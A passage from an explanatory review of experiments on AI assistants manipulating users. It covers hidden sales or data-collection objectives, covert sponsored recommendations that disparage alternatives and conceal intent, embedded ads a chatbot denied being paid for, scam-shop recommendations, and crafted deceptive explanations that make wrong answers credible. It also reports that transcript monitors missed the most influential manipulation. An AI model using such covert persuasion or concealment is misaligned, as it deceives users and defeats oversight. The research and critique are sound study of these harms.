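| **Emotional problems** | | | |
| Shifted to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
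| Shifted to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Found the agent helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for harmful shifts in purchases, 35.8 per cent with the neutral agent and 62.3 per cent with the manipulative one. Depending on which figures are used, the hidden objective added between 27 and 33 percentage points for purchases, compared with about 30 for emotional problems. Sabour and colleagues conclude that people are more susceptible in financial decisions, where harmful shifts were more common overall. However, these shifts were also more common with the neutral agent, and the hidden objective increased them by about the same amount in both settings.

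The list of tactics did not produce more harmful shifts. In purchases it may even have backfired, since more people mentioned signs of a hidden motive. An operator may therefore not need expertise in psychology to steer its customers. But the experiment does not show that a sales target alone is enough, because even the agent without the list was told to consider the user's emotions and the weaknesses that went with their personality.

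Most people did not mention a hidden motive, but Sabour and colleagues never asked about one directly, so some may have suspected one without saying so. The shifts were also in how people rated imaginary options, not in real decisions about purchases or friendships. The experiment shows that people can find a harmful agent helpful and come to prefer what it recommends, but not that they would act on that preference.

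### Changing what people believe

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) measured belief shift in a larger experiment based on PUPPET, their classification of the ways an assistant can manipulate people. They asked 1,035 people in Britain and the United States to pick an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or how to cope with loneliness. Each person rated a related statement from 0 to 100, talked to GPT-4o for five to ten turns, and then rated the statement again. For the investing question, the statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even at high risk.

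Some assistants had a harmful hidden incentive, such as making the user dependent on the chatbot, collecting personal data or selling something. Others had a hidden incentive meant to do good, and a control group had none. The researchers also varied whether the assistant could use a profile of the user's personality and values.

People whose assistant had a harmful incentive had about twice the odds of moving towards the belief it favoured. Doubling the odds less than doubles the probability. If 30 in 100 people would have moved anyway, doubling the odds raises the number to 46.

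Across the whole experiment, ratings moved by an average of 15.7 points, counting increases and decreases alike. If one person's rating rises by 15 points and another's falls by 15, the average movement is 15 points, although the two changes cancel out. The median change, with direction taken into account, was close to zero. The average also includes people whose assistant had no hidden incentive, so it doesn't measure the effect of manipulation.

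Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 115 people and a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found that people's ratings changed by an average of 15.8 points. This suggests that a conversation with either model changes ratings by a similar amount. The researchers also take it as evidence that hidden incentives work in much the same way on different models, but the average again combines the manipulative assistants with the others, so it cannot show that a harmful incentive was equally effective in both.

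Moving towards a "harmful" belief was not always a mistake either. Two of the statements were that AI can provide emotional support and that AI tools can help people learn, and someone who came to agree with these may have heard a good argument. Shen and colleagues also measured beliefs only straight after the conversation, so they could not tell whether the change lasted or affected what people did.

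Shen and colleagues applied four existing methods that use a language model to look for manipulative or unethical persuasion in transcripts. The scores had almost no relation to how far people's beliefs moved, except for a general rating of persuasiveness, which correlated weakly (0.14). A company that searched its conversations for guilt trips and threats could therefore miss the ones that changed people's minds the most.

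Models did better when asked to predict the shift itself, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46, but their forecasts were still poor. The most accurate model was off by 14.3 points on average, compared with 15.7 for a forecast that nobody would change.

### Uneven effects in Google DeepMind's tests

AI companies have begun to run similar tests on their own models. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements. The funds and supplements were fictitious.

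One group talked to a model instructed to argue for a particular side and use manipulative tactics. A second group talked to a model with the same covert goal, but it was told not to deceive people or invent facts. A third group read cards that favoured one side instead of using a chatbot. Afterwards, people could act on their views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus payment. The table shows where the chatbots had a clearly different effect from the cards.

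| | Public policy | Investment | Supplements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened an existing belief | More often with both chatbots | More often with both, especially with tactics | Less often with the goal alone |
| Changed sides | More often with both | More often with both | More often with tactics |
| Agreed in principle to act | More often with both (signing a petition) | No clear difference (seeing a financial adviser) | No clear difference (seeing a health adviser) |
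| Committed money | No clear difference (a donation) | More often with both (investing a bonus) | No clear difference (a trial of the supplement) |

These results show that it is unsafe to infer what people will do from what they believe. In the policy experiments, people who talked to a chatbot were more likely to change sides and to sign a petition, but no more likely to give money. In the supplement experiments, the chatbot with tactics changed people's preferences but didn't make them more willing to pay for the product.

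The weak effects on health decisions are little reassurance. Akbulut and colleagues presented the supplement cards as focus group reviews, which were unusually persuasive, so the chatbot had less room to outperform them. Participants also found the chatbot repetitive on this subject, perhaps because of its safety training. A different model might do better, as might the same model on a topic it handles more freely.

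The strong effects on investment also need careful interpretation. The study compared a chatbot with a set of cards, both one-sided, so it shows the effect of adding conversation but not the effect of adding a hidden objective to an honest conversation. As Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge, people may have invested more because the chatbot let them explore the details. The researchers also had the model argue for the safe fund with some people and the risky fund with others, so following its advice was not necessarily harmful.

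The experiment allows a better test of whether tactics matter, because both versions of the chatbot had the same goal. In the policy conversations, the chatbot used manipulative tactics in 30.3 per cent of responses when instructed to and in 8.8 per cent when not, yet the two versions were about equally effective. As in Sabour and colleagues' experiment, more manipulation did not reliably produce more influence. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in belief, though the chatbot may have tried them because people were resisting.

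People in India also differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a company that tests its assistant only on Americans may learn little about how it will affect users elsewhere.

### Choosing a sponsored book

Most of these experiments measured opinions about imaginary choices. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, instead asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book they expected to receive. The catalogue held 5,495 real books, and the researchers randomly marked a fifth of those on display as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page, while others talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

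Participants then said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books they thought the system had promoted. The last column of the table gives the average share of the books they named that were sponsored. People who noticed no bias counted as zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
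| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade and to conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

About 20 per cent of people would have picked a sponsored book by chance. Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference, but telling the chatbot to persuade people more than doubled the share who chose a sponsored book. The result was similar for all five models.

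The models seldom invented facts about the books. They described sponsored books with superlatives and related them to the reader's tastes, while they gave the other books short, flat descriptions or added caveats. Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model played down the alternatives in this way. Salvi and colleagues did not assign the techniques at random, so they cannot be sure that the techniques caused the choices. But the pattern suggests that checking an assistant's claims offers limited protection, since a reader might confirm every statement about the sponsored book without learning what was good about the others.

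When the chatbot hid its intentions, it lost about half of its influence, because a model that must avoid suspicion has to praise and disparage less. The share of people who chose a sponsored book fell from 41 to 21 percentage points above chance. The chatbot still swayed far more people than the neutral one did, and only 14.6 per cent of its users reported any bias. Those who did notice something could usually say which books it had promoted.

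Labels and a warning helped people identify the promotion but did not clearly change what they chose. The drop from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent could be due to chance, though the data are also compatible with a reduction of about 12 percentage points. The researchers collected the two figures a few weeks apart, so the comparison is slightly less reliable. A label shows that a book is sponsored but not that the chatbot is also playing down the books without labels.

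This experiment is good evidence of reliance, because people expected their choice to be real. It is weaker evidence of harm, because the researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse on average than the rest. When Salvi and colleagues offered a dollar in place of the chosen book, roughly a third of people kept the book, with no reliable difference between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, and by about one point among people who used the search page.

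Most people therefore preferred a dollar to the book they had just chosen, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. They can't have cared much about their choice, which probably made it easier to influence. The same chatbot might have less success with someone choosing a mortgage.

### Advertisements inside the answers

The readers in Salvi and colleagues' experiment knew they were shopping. In *Ads that Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025) at the University of Michigan studied people who had come to a chatbot for something else. According to an early version of the paper (2024), they told 179 participants that the study was assessing a chatbot's personality. The participants then used the chatbot for tasks such as planning meals and drafting a cover letter.

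Participants used one of three chatbots. One was an ordinary chatbot, and the other two built a profile of the user from the conversation and worked suitable products into their answers. One of these two also showed a small "Sponsored" link in the corner. Half the people using each chatbot had a version running on GPT-4o and the rest had one running on an older model, GPT-3.5, which made six groups of about 30 people. In the groups with advertisements, a product came up about eight times in a typical conversation.

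Between 67 and 88 per cent of the people in these groups noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant assumed that the chatbot had mentioned two online learning companies because they were popular and reliable. This was a reasonable assumption, because a model trained on text from the internet will often mention popular brands without payment. Other people mistook the advertisers' links for references, and so took the advertisements as signs of trustworthiness.

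Participants rated GPT-4o as more credible and more helpful with hidden advertisements than without them, even though another language model, acting as a judge, scored the answers with advertisements lower. A developer who trained a model on these participants' ratings would therefore reward it for advertising. Participants who used the older model with hidden advertisements had the least favourable view of the products, and that model struggled to stop advertising when they asked it to.

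Labelling the advertisements made people more sceptical. People who used GPT-4o with labelled advertisements rated it lower on every quality than those who saw the same advertisements without labels, and they were less inclined to take its suggestions. They still rated it as more helpful and credible than did people who used the version with no advertisements. About half of the 58 people shown labels did not notice them, and no more than four clicked the link explaining why they were seeing the advertisement.

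About 18 people instead asked the chatbot about the advertisements, and many of them wanted it to leave the products out. One asked whether it was a "spokesbot" for a brand. Another complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise. When users ask an assistant about its motives, the answer comes from the system they suspect, and the operator can influence that answer too.

Tang and colleagues' experiment mainly measured trust and self-reported reactions. Twenty-one participants said they would follow the chatbot's suggestions, but some of them had seen no advertisements, and the suggestions included recipes and exercise plans as well as products. The researchers did not record whether anyone bought anything. The groups were also small, and the chatbot advertised at every relevant opportunity, so a commercial chatbot that advertised once a week would probably be harder to detect.

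### Advertising in commercial chatbots

Advertising has reached the main commercial assistants, but mostly in a more visible form than the Michigan chatbot used. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) dates this to 2023, when Microsoft began running advertisements in Bing Chat, now Copilot. According to *Just Ask for a Table*, Google extended advertisements to the desktop version of AI Overviews, the AI summaries above its search results, in May 2025. OpenAI began a trial of advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, and within six weeks it was reportedly bringing in revenue at a rate of about $100 million a year.

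*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes how companies used AI products for advertising as of May 2026. ChatGPT could show sponsored items below its answers to people on its free and cheapest plans, but not on more expensive ones. Google placed advertisements above and below its AI Overviews and, in some countries, inside them. Meta used people's conversations with its assistant to choose which advertisements they saw on Facebook and Instagram.

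An advertisement below an answer does not give the assistant a hidden objective if the answer would have been the same without it. OpenAI has said that advertisers will not be able to alter ChatGPT's replies. Salvi and colleagues' results suggest that this restriction matters a lot, because listing sponsored books first had little effect, while instructing the model to promote them had a large one.

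Users can't tell from the answers whether such a promise is being kept. A recommendation for a well-known brand looks the same whether the model learned it from the internet or a sponsor paid for it. An outside auditor would need to see the system prompt and compare the model's answers with and without the sponsor. Tang and Shin think personalised advertisements within the answers are only a step away from current practice. They suggest that users watch for small labels, unfamiliar brands and sudden changes of tone, but a capable model could avoid the last two.

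### When outsiders have fooled the chatbot

An assistant can also direct users to a fraud when neither it nor its operator has anything to gain. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, November 2026) reported a test by the company Podqi. Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy about 151 brands, whether the brands shipped abroad and what their regional websites were. It counted the answers that included risky sites, such as those that impersonated real shops, posed as shops that had closed or sold knock-offs.

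Risky sites appeared in 15 per cent of Perplexity's answers, 8 per cent of ChatGPT's and 4 per cent of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed one, 57 per cent recommended it as a place to shop, 34 per cent listed it without comment and only 9 per cent warned the user against it. Small brands were most likely to lose out to a risky site.

The people behind a fake shop deceive users through the chatbot, because they profit from the false belief it passes on. The chatbot itself has made an honest error. Removing every sponsor and secret instruction would not correct that error, and an auditor who read the system prompt would find nothing wrong with it. The operator would have to improve how the system judges websites, and shoppers would have to check the site independently before entering card details.

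Podqi tested the chatbots' answers, not shoppers' behaviour, so its figures do not show how many people trusted the recommendations or lost money. Some shoppers would have recognised a strange web address. But a single purchase from a fake shop can cost real money, whereas participants in the experiments on hidden objectives risked, at most, losing a small bonus or getting a book they did not much want.

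## How explanations make wrong answers credible

A language model can write reasons for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. People often expose a weak case when they have to give reasons, but a shopper who asks a chatbot to justify a doubtful recommendation may get a convincing explanation anyway. A user who cannot check the answer has little to judge except how good the reasons sound.

### Why an explanation can replace a check

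Checking an answer means comparing it with something the assistant does not control, such as a textbook, a second opinion or the user's own calculation. An explanation is not an independent check because it comes from the same source as the answer, but it can help by giving the user a fact to look up or a step to work through. If the user does neither, they end up judging whether the answer sounds right, which is easier than judging whether it is right.

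*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) studies attacks that exploit this substitution. The attacker leaves the model's wrong answer alone and controls only the explanation. For example, an attacker might alter the template a hospital's software uses to write explanations, or intercept a financial assistant's text and rewrite it before the customer sees it. The user then reads an adversarial explanation, one written to make a wrong answer credible.

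To produce such explanations, Fan and colleagues gave the language model Llama 3.3 a multiple-choice question with an answer already selected. They told it to assume the answer was correct and argue for it in two to five sentences. One question asked what keeps food out of the larynx during swallowing. The selected answer was the upward movement of the epiglottis, a flap above the airway, which is wrong because the epiglottis folds down. The explanation compared the epiglottis to "a smart lid that temporarily covers the airway" and cited a standard physiology textbook, including its ISBN.

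A reader who pictured the lid might have realised that it must come down to close. But a good teacher might well use the same comparison, and the reference suggests that someone has already checked the claim. A language model can write a plausible explanation without the knowledge of swallowing needed for a correct one, because it has learned from its training how explanations usually read.

Explanations can mislead even when nobody is attacking. Some models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) points out that people often read this text as a record of how the model reached its answer, despite evidence that it may not be one.

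### The claim that explanations increase trust

Before chatbots, most research on explanations concerned classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, such as loan applicants into good and bad risks. Many researchers assumed that people would trust a classifier more if it explained its decisions. In *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (2021), Kästner, Langer and colleagues collected dozens of papers that link explanations to trust. They found that some experiments supported the assumption, but others found no effect, and in one experiment too much information eroded trust. Kästner and colleagues suggest that an explanation may fail to increase trust because the user already trusts the system completely, cannot understand the explanation, or learns from it that the system has a fault.

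When a system is bad, users should learn of its faults. Kästner and colleagues therefore advise designers to aim for trustworthiness, and argue that accurate explanations contribute to it by giving users good reason to believe that a system works properly.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, showed how a misleading explanation can win trust for a bad system. They built a classifier that used race and gender to decide which defendants were too risky to release on bail. They then explained it with a short list of rules that closely matched its decisions but mentioned only acceptable factors, such as earlier spells in jail and missed court dates. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times as likely to trust the classifier when they saw this explanation as when they saw the real rules. This ratio alone doesn't show how many experts were fooled, since it could describe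 a rise from 2 to about 20 per cent or from 10 to 98 per cent.

The trick works because researchers usually judge such explanations by their fidelity, the share of cases in which the explanation and the classifier agree. Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that even an explanation with perfect fidelity can mislead. Suppose a bank's classifier rejects everyone from one ethnic group and nobody else, and the members of that group all live in one district where no one else lives. The explanation that the bank rejects applicants from that district matches every decision but hides the real rule. An auditor who only compared the explanation with the decisions would find nothing wrong.

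Ordinary readers do not seem much better protected. In *Deceptive AI Explanations*, Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2022) used a classifier that labelled film reviews as positive or negative and highlighted the words that supported the label. In randomly chosen cases, they reversed the label and highlighted words that supported the reversed one. The 140 people whose answers they kept rated their agreement that the label was correct on a scale from 1 to 5, averaging 3.74 for genuine labels and 3.58 for reversed ones. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so people noticed something, but the difference is too small to be of much use to any one reader.

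Schneider and colleagues also tested whether software could spot deceptive explanations. A detector trained on labelled examples of honest and deceptive explanations was right more than 90 per cent of the time when the deception was severe. When it was slight, accuracy rarely exceeded 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Someone who knows both the subject and the classifier has to label those examples. Detectors that worked without labels caught only the more severe deceptions, and they depended on a good guess about the classifier's design.

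Users can't detect every deceptive explanation without some knowledge of the subject. If a system calls every cat a dog and every dog a cat, and explains each decision to match, someone who knows nothing about cats and dogs can't detect the deception. Schneider and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Other deceptions are easier to expose. If two loan applications differ only in the applicant's gender and the bank accepts just one, gender affected the decision, even if the explanation never mentions it.

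### An experiment with forty questions

Classifiers produced explanations made of rules and highlighted words. Fan and colleagues studied what happens when a language model can write free-form explanations. They recruited 205 people from an American university and from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each person saw 40 exam questions in random order, each with an AI's answer and explanation. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong.

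The researchers varied the explanations along four dimensions.

| Dimension | Versions |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Step by step; by analogy; by naming the deciding factors; by describing what would have changed the answer; with a stated level of uncertainty; by reframing the question; or a bare statement |
| Evidence | Citations and statistics; equations and proofs; or no outside evidence |
| Tone | Neutral, sympathetic or flattering |
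| Presentation | Plain text, or visual emphasis such as bold type and tables |

Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and chose a reason for each rating: the explanation, their own confidence about the answer, their attitude to AI, or something else.

To measure the damage, Fan and colleagues define the trust miscalibration gap:

Δ*T*(*q*, *s*) = E[*T*(*u*, *q*, *A*)] − E[*T*(*u*, *q*, *B*)]

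Here *T* is the trust that user *u* reports on question *q*, and E means the average over users. *A* is an adversarial explanation in style *s*, and *B* is an honest explanation of the right answer. The gap is well below zero if users can tell right answers from wrong ones, zero if they trust both equally, and positive if they trust the wrong answers more.

When people said they had relied on the explanation, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. Trust in wrong answers was therefore only 0.06 lower, or 98.7 per cent of trust in right ones. The table gives the same comparison for the other reasons. Its last row combines all the ratings, using the averages Fan and colleagues report for each subject.

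| Reason for the rating | Share of wrong-answer ratings | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers | Gap | Trust retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 65% | 4.53 | 4.59 | −0.06 | 98.7% |
| Own knowledge | 20% | 4.47 | 5.76 | −1.29 | 77.6% |
| Attitude to AI | 14% | 4.03 | 3.98 | +0.05 | 101.3% |
| All ratings | 100% | 4.43 | 4.81 | −0.38 | 92.1% |

Fan and colleagues conclude that people who rely on persuasive explanations cannot detect wrong answers. People who relied on their own knowledge did much better, but their average rating for wrong answers was still above 4, the middle of the scale, so they were often confident in false answers.

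### How much the near-tie proves

The difference of 0.06 is small for a seven-point scale and was not statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced it. This does not prove that the true difference is zero, because the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.18 to +0.05, which is compatible with slightly less trust in wrong answers or slightly more. To show that two averages are practically equal, researchers should decide in advance how small a difference they will ignore. The averages here would probably count as practically equal with a threshold of 0.2 points, but not with a threshold of 0.1.

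A more serious problem is that the near-tie covers only the ratings that people attributed to the explanation. Someone who knows that the epiglottis folds down will probably rate the wrong answer low and attribute this to her own knowledge, which excludes her rating from the comparison. Many of the people who caught an error would have been excluded this way, so those who remained were bound to look easier to fool.

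Across all the ratings, people trusted wrong answers less than right ones. Fan and colleagues put the difference at 0.37 points, far more than chance would explain. That figure may slightly understate the gap, because right answers were scarce in mathematics, social science and law, where people were good at telling them from wrong ones. Giving every subject equal weight widens the gap to about 0.45 points. Participants therefore noticed some of the wrong answers, but still gave wrong answers most of the trust they gave right ones.

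"Most of the trust" also overstates the problem. The scale starts at 1, so a person who gave every wrong answer the lowest possible rating would still appear to retain 22 per cent of a trust score of 4.59. The gap in points is a safer measure than the percentage.

The study also measured trust only by self-report. The sample question was about how much participants trusted the explanation, and a reader can admire an explanation without being willing to act on the answer. Participants did not have to accept or reject anything, and they lost nothing by being wrong.

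Finally, three-quarters of the answers were wrong, and trust fell by about 0.2 points over the 40 questions. Participants who grew suspicious may have rated the right answers lower too, which would have narrowed the gap. The gap might be wider for an assistant that is usually right.

### Which explanations and questions caused the most trouble

Citations and statistics increased trust more consistently than other kinds of evidence, across nearly all subjects. In mathematics and logic, equations worked about as well. A neutral tone generally earned more trust than sympathy or flattery. Fan and colleagues conclude that adversarial explanations work best when they resemble expert writing.

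Citations are meant to make answers easier to check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites studies in which links to sources helped reduce over-reliance, though few people opened them. If readers seldom follow citations, an attacker can benefit from citing a source that does not support the answer.

The finding about citations in general is more reliable than the ranking of particular styles. Fan and colleagues report that the two most effective combinations both used citations and a neutral tone, with gaps of +0.91 and +0.86. But the four dimensions allow 126 combinations, so each combination averaged about 45 ratings of wrong answers and only 15 of right ones. With so few ratings, some combinations would score far above the rest by chance.

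Difficulty had a large effect. The researchers had another language model, GPT-4o, grade the questions, and then compared trust at three levels.

| Difficulty | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Medium | 4.79 | 4.88 | −0.09 |
| Hard | 4.73 | 4.53 | +0.20 |

People trusted wrong answers much less than right ones on easy questions, but slightly more on hard questions. Fan and colleagues suggest that people become less sure of themselves as questions get harder and so defer to the explanation. That would explain equal trust in right and wrong answers, but not greater trust in wrong ones. Perhaps a true explanation of a difficult point is harder to follow than an invented one, which can be as simple as its author likes.

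Participants also trusted wrong answers more than right ones in biology and health (5.10 against 4.76) and in business (5.07 against 4.56). They trusted right answers more in mathematics, in social science and law, and in politics and history, by more than one point in each. Fan and colleagues attribute this to a difference between subjects that depend on facts and those that depend on reasoning or interpretation. But history questions depend on facts too, so the participants may just have known more about history than about medicine.

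The effects of users' own characteristics are less certain. People with bachelor's or master's degrees trusted wrong answers 0.56 to 0.59 points less than right ones, while the difference was 0.19 to 0.26 points for people without a degree. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, the difference was only 0.14 points, which could be due to chance. Many people of that age have not had time to finish a degree, so the small differences for young people and for people without a degree may come from the same participants. The largest difference for any age group was 1.07 points, among people aged 65 or over, but that group had only five participants.

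Fan and colleagues also list people who already trusted AI strongly among the most vulnerable, but by the study's own measure, these people told right answers from wrong ones better than the sceptics did. They rated wrong answers 4.61 and right answers 5.78, the widest gap of any group sorted by initial trust, though they were more trusting overall. There were only about five of them, too few to support either conclusion.

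### Does the explanation do the persuading?

Every participant in Fan and colleagues' experiment saw an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have trusted the wrong answers as much without one. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested this in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025). They asked 589 Americans to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI gave its verdict and participants could revise their rating. About half of the participants saw only a label, "This is true" or "This is false". The rest also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. In both groups, about half the verdicts were wrong.

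The table shows the average final ratings, calculated from the study's regression results.

| What the AI provided | Belief in false headlines | Belief in true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Correct label with an explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong label | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong label with an explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

The wrong label increased belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and the explanation added about another 0.25. The combined increase was large enough that people who read deceptive explanations believed false headlines more than true ones.

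Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, and conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive. This conclusion is weaker because the ratings had unequal room to move. Someone who already rates a false headline 2 out of 5 can move only one point when the AI correctly calls it false, but three points when the AI calls it true. Honest explanations may have changed ratings less because those ratings needed less correction.

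Explanations also had no reliable extra effect when another 610 people judged trivia, although wrong labels did mislead them. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, a 2024 version of the study, includes an example that classes the statement that an aeroplane's black box is black as true and the explanation that it is orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are in fact orange. One bad item out of 28 would not change the averages much, but it shows how easily people looking for errors can accept a plausible explanation.

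Palod and colleagues asked people to judge an AI's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which the participants could follow but mostly couldn't solve. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly. When participants saw only the answer, they accepted 61 per cent of right answers and 53 per cent of wrong ones. When they also saw an explanation that argued for the answer, they accepted 75 per cent of right answers and 58 per cent of wrong ones.

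The explanation increased acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones, so the figures do not quite support Palod and colleagues' description of such explanations as persuasive but not informative. Each group had only 25 people, so the five-point rise in acceptance of wrong answers could easily be due to chance. But even with money at stake and an explanation to read, people accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

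Explanations can also help people find errors. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with help from an AI. When its prediction was wrong, 27.5 per cent of those who saw only the prediction gave the right answer, compared with 47.5 per cent of those who also saw an explanation from a language model. Agreement with right predictions also rose, from 62.5 to 89.2 per cent. An LSAT question contains the information needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. The exam problems in Palod and colleagues' study required outside knowledge that participants lacked. This may be why explanations helped more on the LSAT, although the studies also differ in other ways.

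People do not always check an AI's advice, even when they can. For *Rethinking Explainable AI*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) showed 50 people maps with several routes, each marked with its travel time. After participants chose a route, an AI recommended one that served its own interests and was usually longer. One version of the AI gave them many true but irrelevant remarks about traffic signals and topography. Another compared its route only with worse ones. Each of these versions changed people's choices more than 43 per cent of the time, compared with 10.7 per cent for a version that gave no explicit explanation.

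This experiment measured choices, so it usefully complements Fan and colleagues' ratings, though nobody had to drive the longer route. The comparison does not isolate the effect of explanations, because the version without them also differed in listing the routes in a table ranked by speed. Some of its users may have stuck with their choice because the table made the faster route obvious. Jones and colleagues' experiment, in which a conversation persuaded more people than a bare hint, has a similar limit, since a conversation adds more than reasons. Jones and colleagues suggest that their science and logic questions may have particularly suited the information-dense way language models argue.

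### Whether logical flaws protect readers

If people judge explanations by how they sound, they might notice when one is badly argued. Danry and colleagues tested this by sorting their explanations into logically valid and invalid ones. An explanation is valid if its truth would guarantee that the AI's label was correct. For example, one headline reported that the news channel Newsmax planned to expand, and the explanation supporting it was that Newsmax had backed Donald Trump and hired his former campaign manager. This explanation is invalid because both claims could be true even if Newsmax had no plan to expand.

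People believed false headlines somewhat less when the AI's deceptive explanation was logically flawed. In the regression results, average belief was about 2.35 with a flawed explanation and 2.6 with a valid one, both still above the 1.7 to 1.8 found when the AI was honest. Flaws made no reliable difference when the AI argued that a true headline was false, or when people judged trivia.

Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to recognise invalid arguments, but they did not test any training. Such teaching might help with careless deception, but a valid argument can still start from a false premise. For example, "All vaccines contain mercury, so this vaccine contains mercury" is valid, and a reader has to know something about vaccines to reject it. An attacker can instruct a model to produce arguments like this.

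General thinking skills did not clearly help either. People who did well on a test of resisting tempting but wrong answers were no less likely to believe the deceptive explanations. Those who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a headline were more likely to believe a false one when the AI explained why it was true. This seems to conflict with the results of Fan and colleagues, whose participants did best when they relied on their own knowledge. But Danry and colleagues asked people how much they knew after showing them the AI's verdict, so some may have felt knowledgeable because they had just read the explanation.

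## How warmth and agreement affect trust

A chatbot can win trust by how it treats the user, as well as by giving convincing explanations. It may be warm, meaning that its language leads people to see it as friendly and well-intentioned, and it may agree with them. Warmth and agreement often occur together, as when a chatbot calls a doubtful business plan brilliant, but a chatbot can also tell a user kindly that he is mistaken or agree with him in a neutral tone. Sycophancy, which is agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy or good advice, can therefore occur with or without warmth.

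### Why a personal tone lowers suspicion

People apply the habits of human conversation to computers, even when they know they are not talking to a person. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) reviews research on this tendency, called "computers are social actors". For example, a compliment from a computer can please people about as much as one from a person, and people trust programs more when their wording suggests an agreeable personality.

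In a text chat, users can't see a face or hear a voice, so they give more weight to the wording. But a chatbot's wording reveals less about it than a person's manner reveals about them. Sun and Wang point out that people have fairly stable dispositions, while a program can change its tone and opinions from one message to the next. An operator can make almost any chatbot friendly by adding a sentence to its instructions, so friendliness is weak evidence that a chatbot serves the user rather than a sponsor.

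People also have suspicions specific to machines, such as the "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgements or detect emotions. This assumption can protect users by making them hesitate before taking a program's advice on a personal matter. A program that chats like a person gives them less reason to think of it as a machine, so they may not become suspicious.

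### False health advice from a chatty assistant

Mengqi Liao and Sundar tested this explanation in an experiment with 477 people, reported in *Chat but Verify*. (Mengqi Liao is not the Liao who wrote with Sundar in 2022.) The researchers asked participants to help test a new AI health assistant, according to the Penn State University article *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026). Each participant sent the assistant one question from a prepared list and received false information in either a highly conversational or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

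People found the false information more credible when the style was highly conversational. This style also made them less likely to think of the assistant as a cold machine, which went with higher trust, as expected if style affects trust by making the assistant seem less like a machine. An earlier summary of the study instead attributes the effect to people feeling that someone was with them. Both explanations may be right. The effect of style is better established than the reason for it, because the researchers assigned the style at random but could only measure people's perceptions.

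The researchers also varied the warnings and checks that participants saw. Some participants saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others were required to click a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer, and others could choose whether to click it. The rest had no warning or button. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, not among those who saw only the icon. Nearly half of those who had the choice clicked it.

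People who chose to check may have been more doubtful from the start, so their lower trust is weak evidence that the optional button helped. The required check is a fairer test because nobody could avoid it. But all participants received false information, so the experiment cannot show whether people who checked a true answer would have kept trusting it. The check was also provided by researchers who wanted users to learn the truth, while a dishonest operator could offer a button that confirms whatever its chatbot has written.

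### Friendlier words around the same answer

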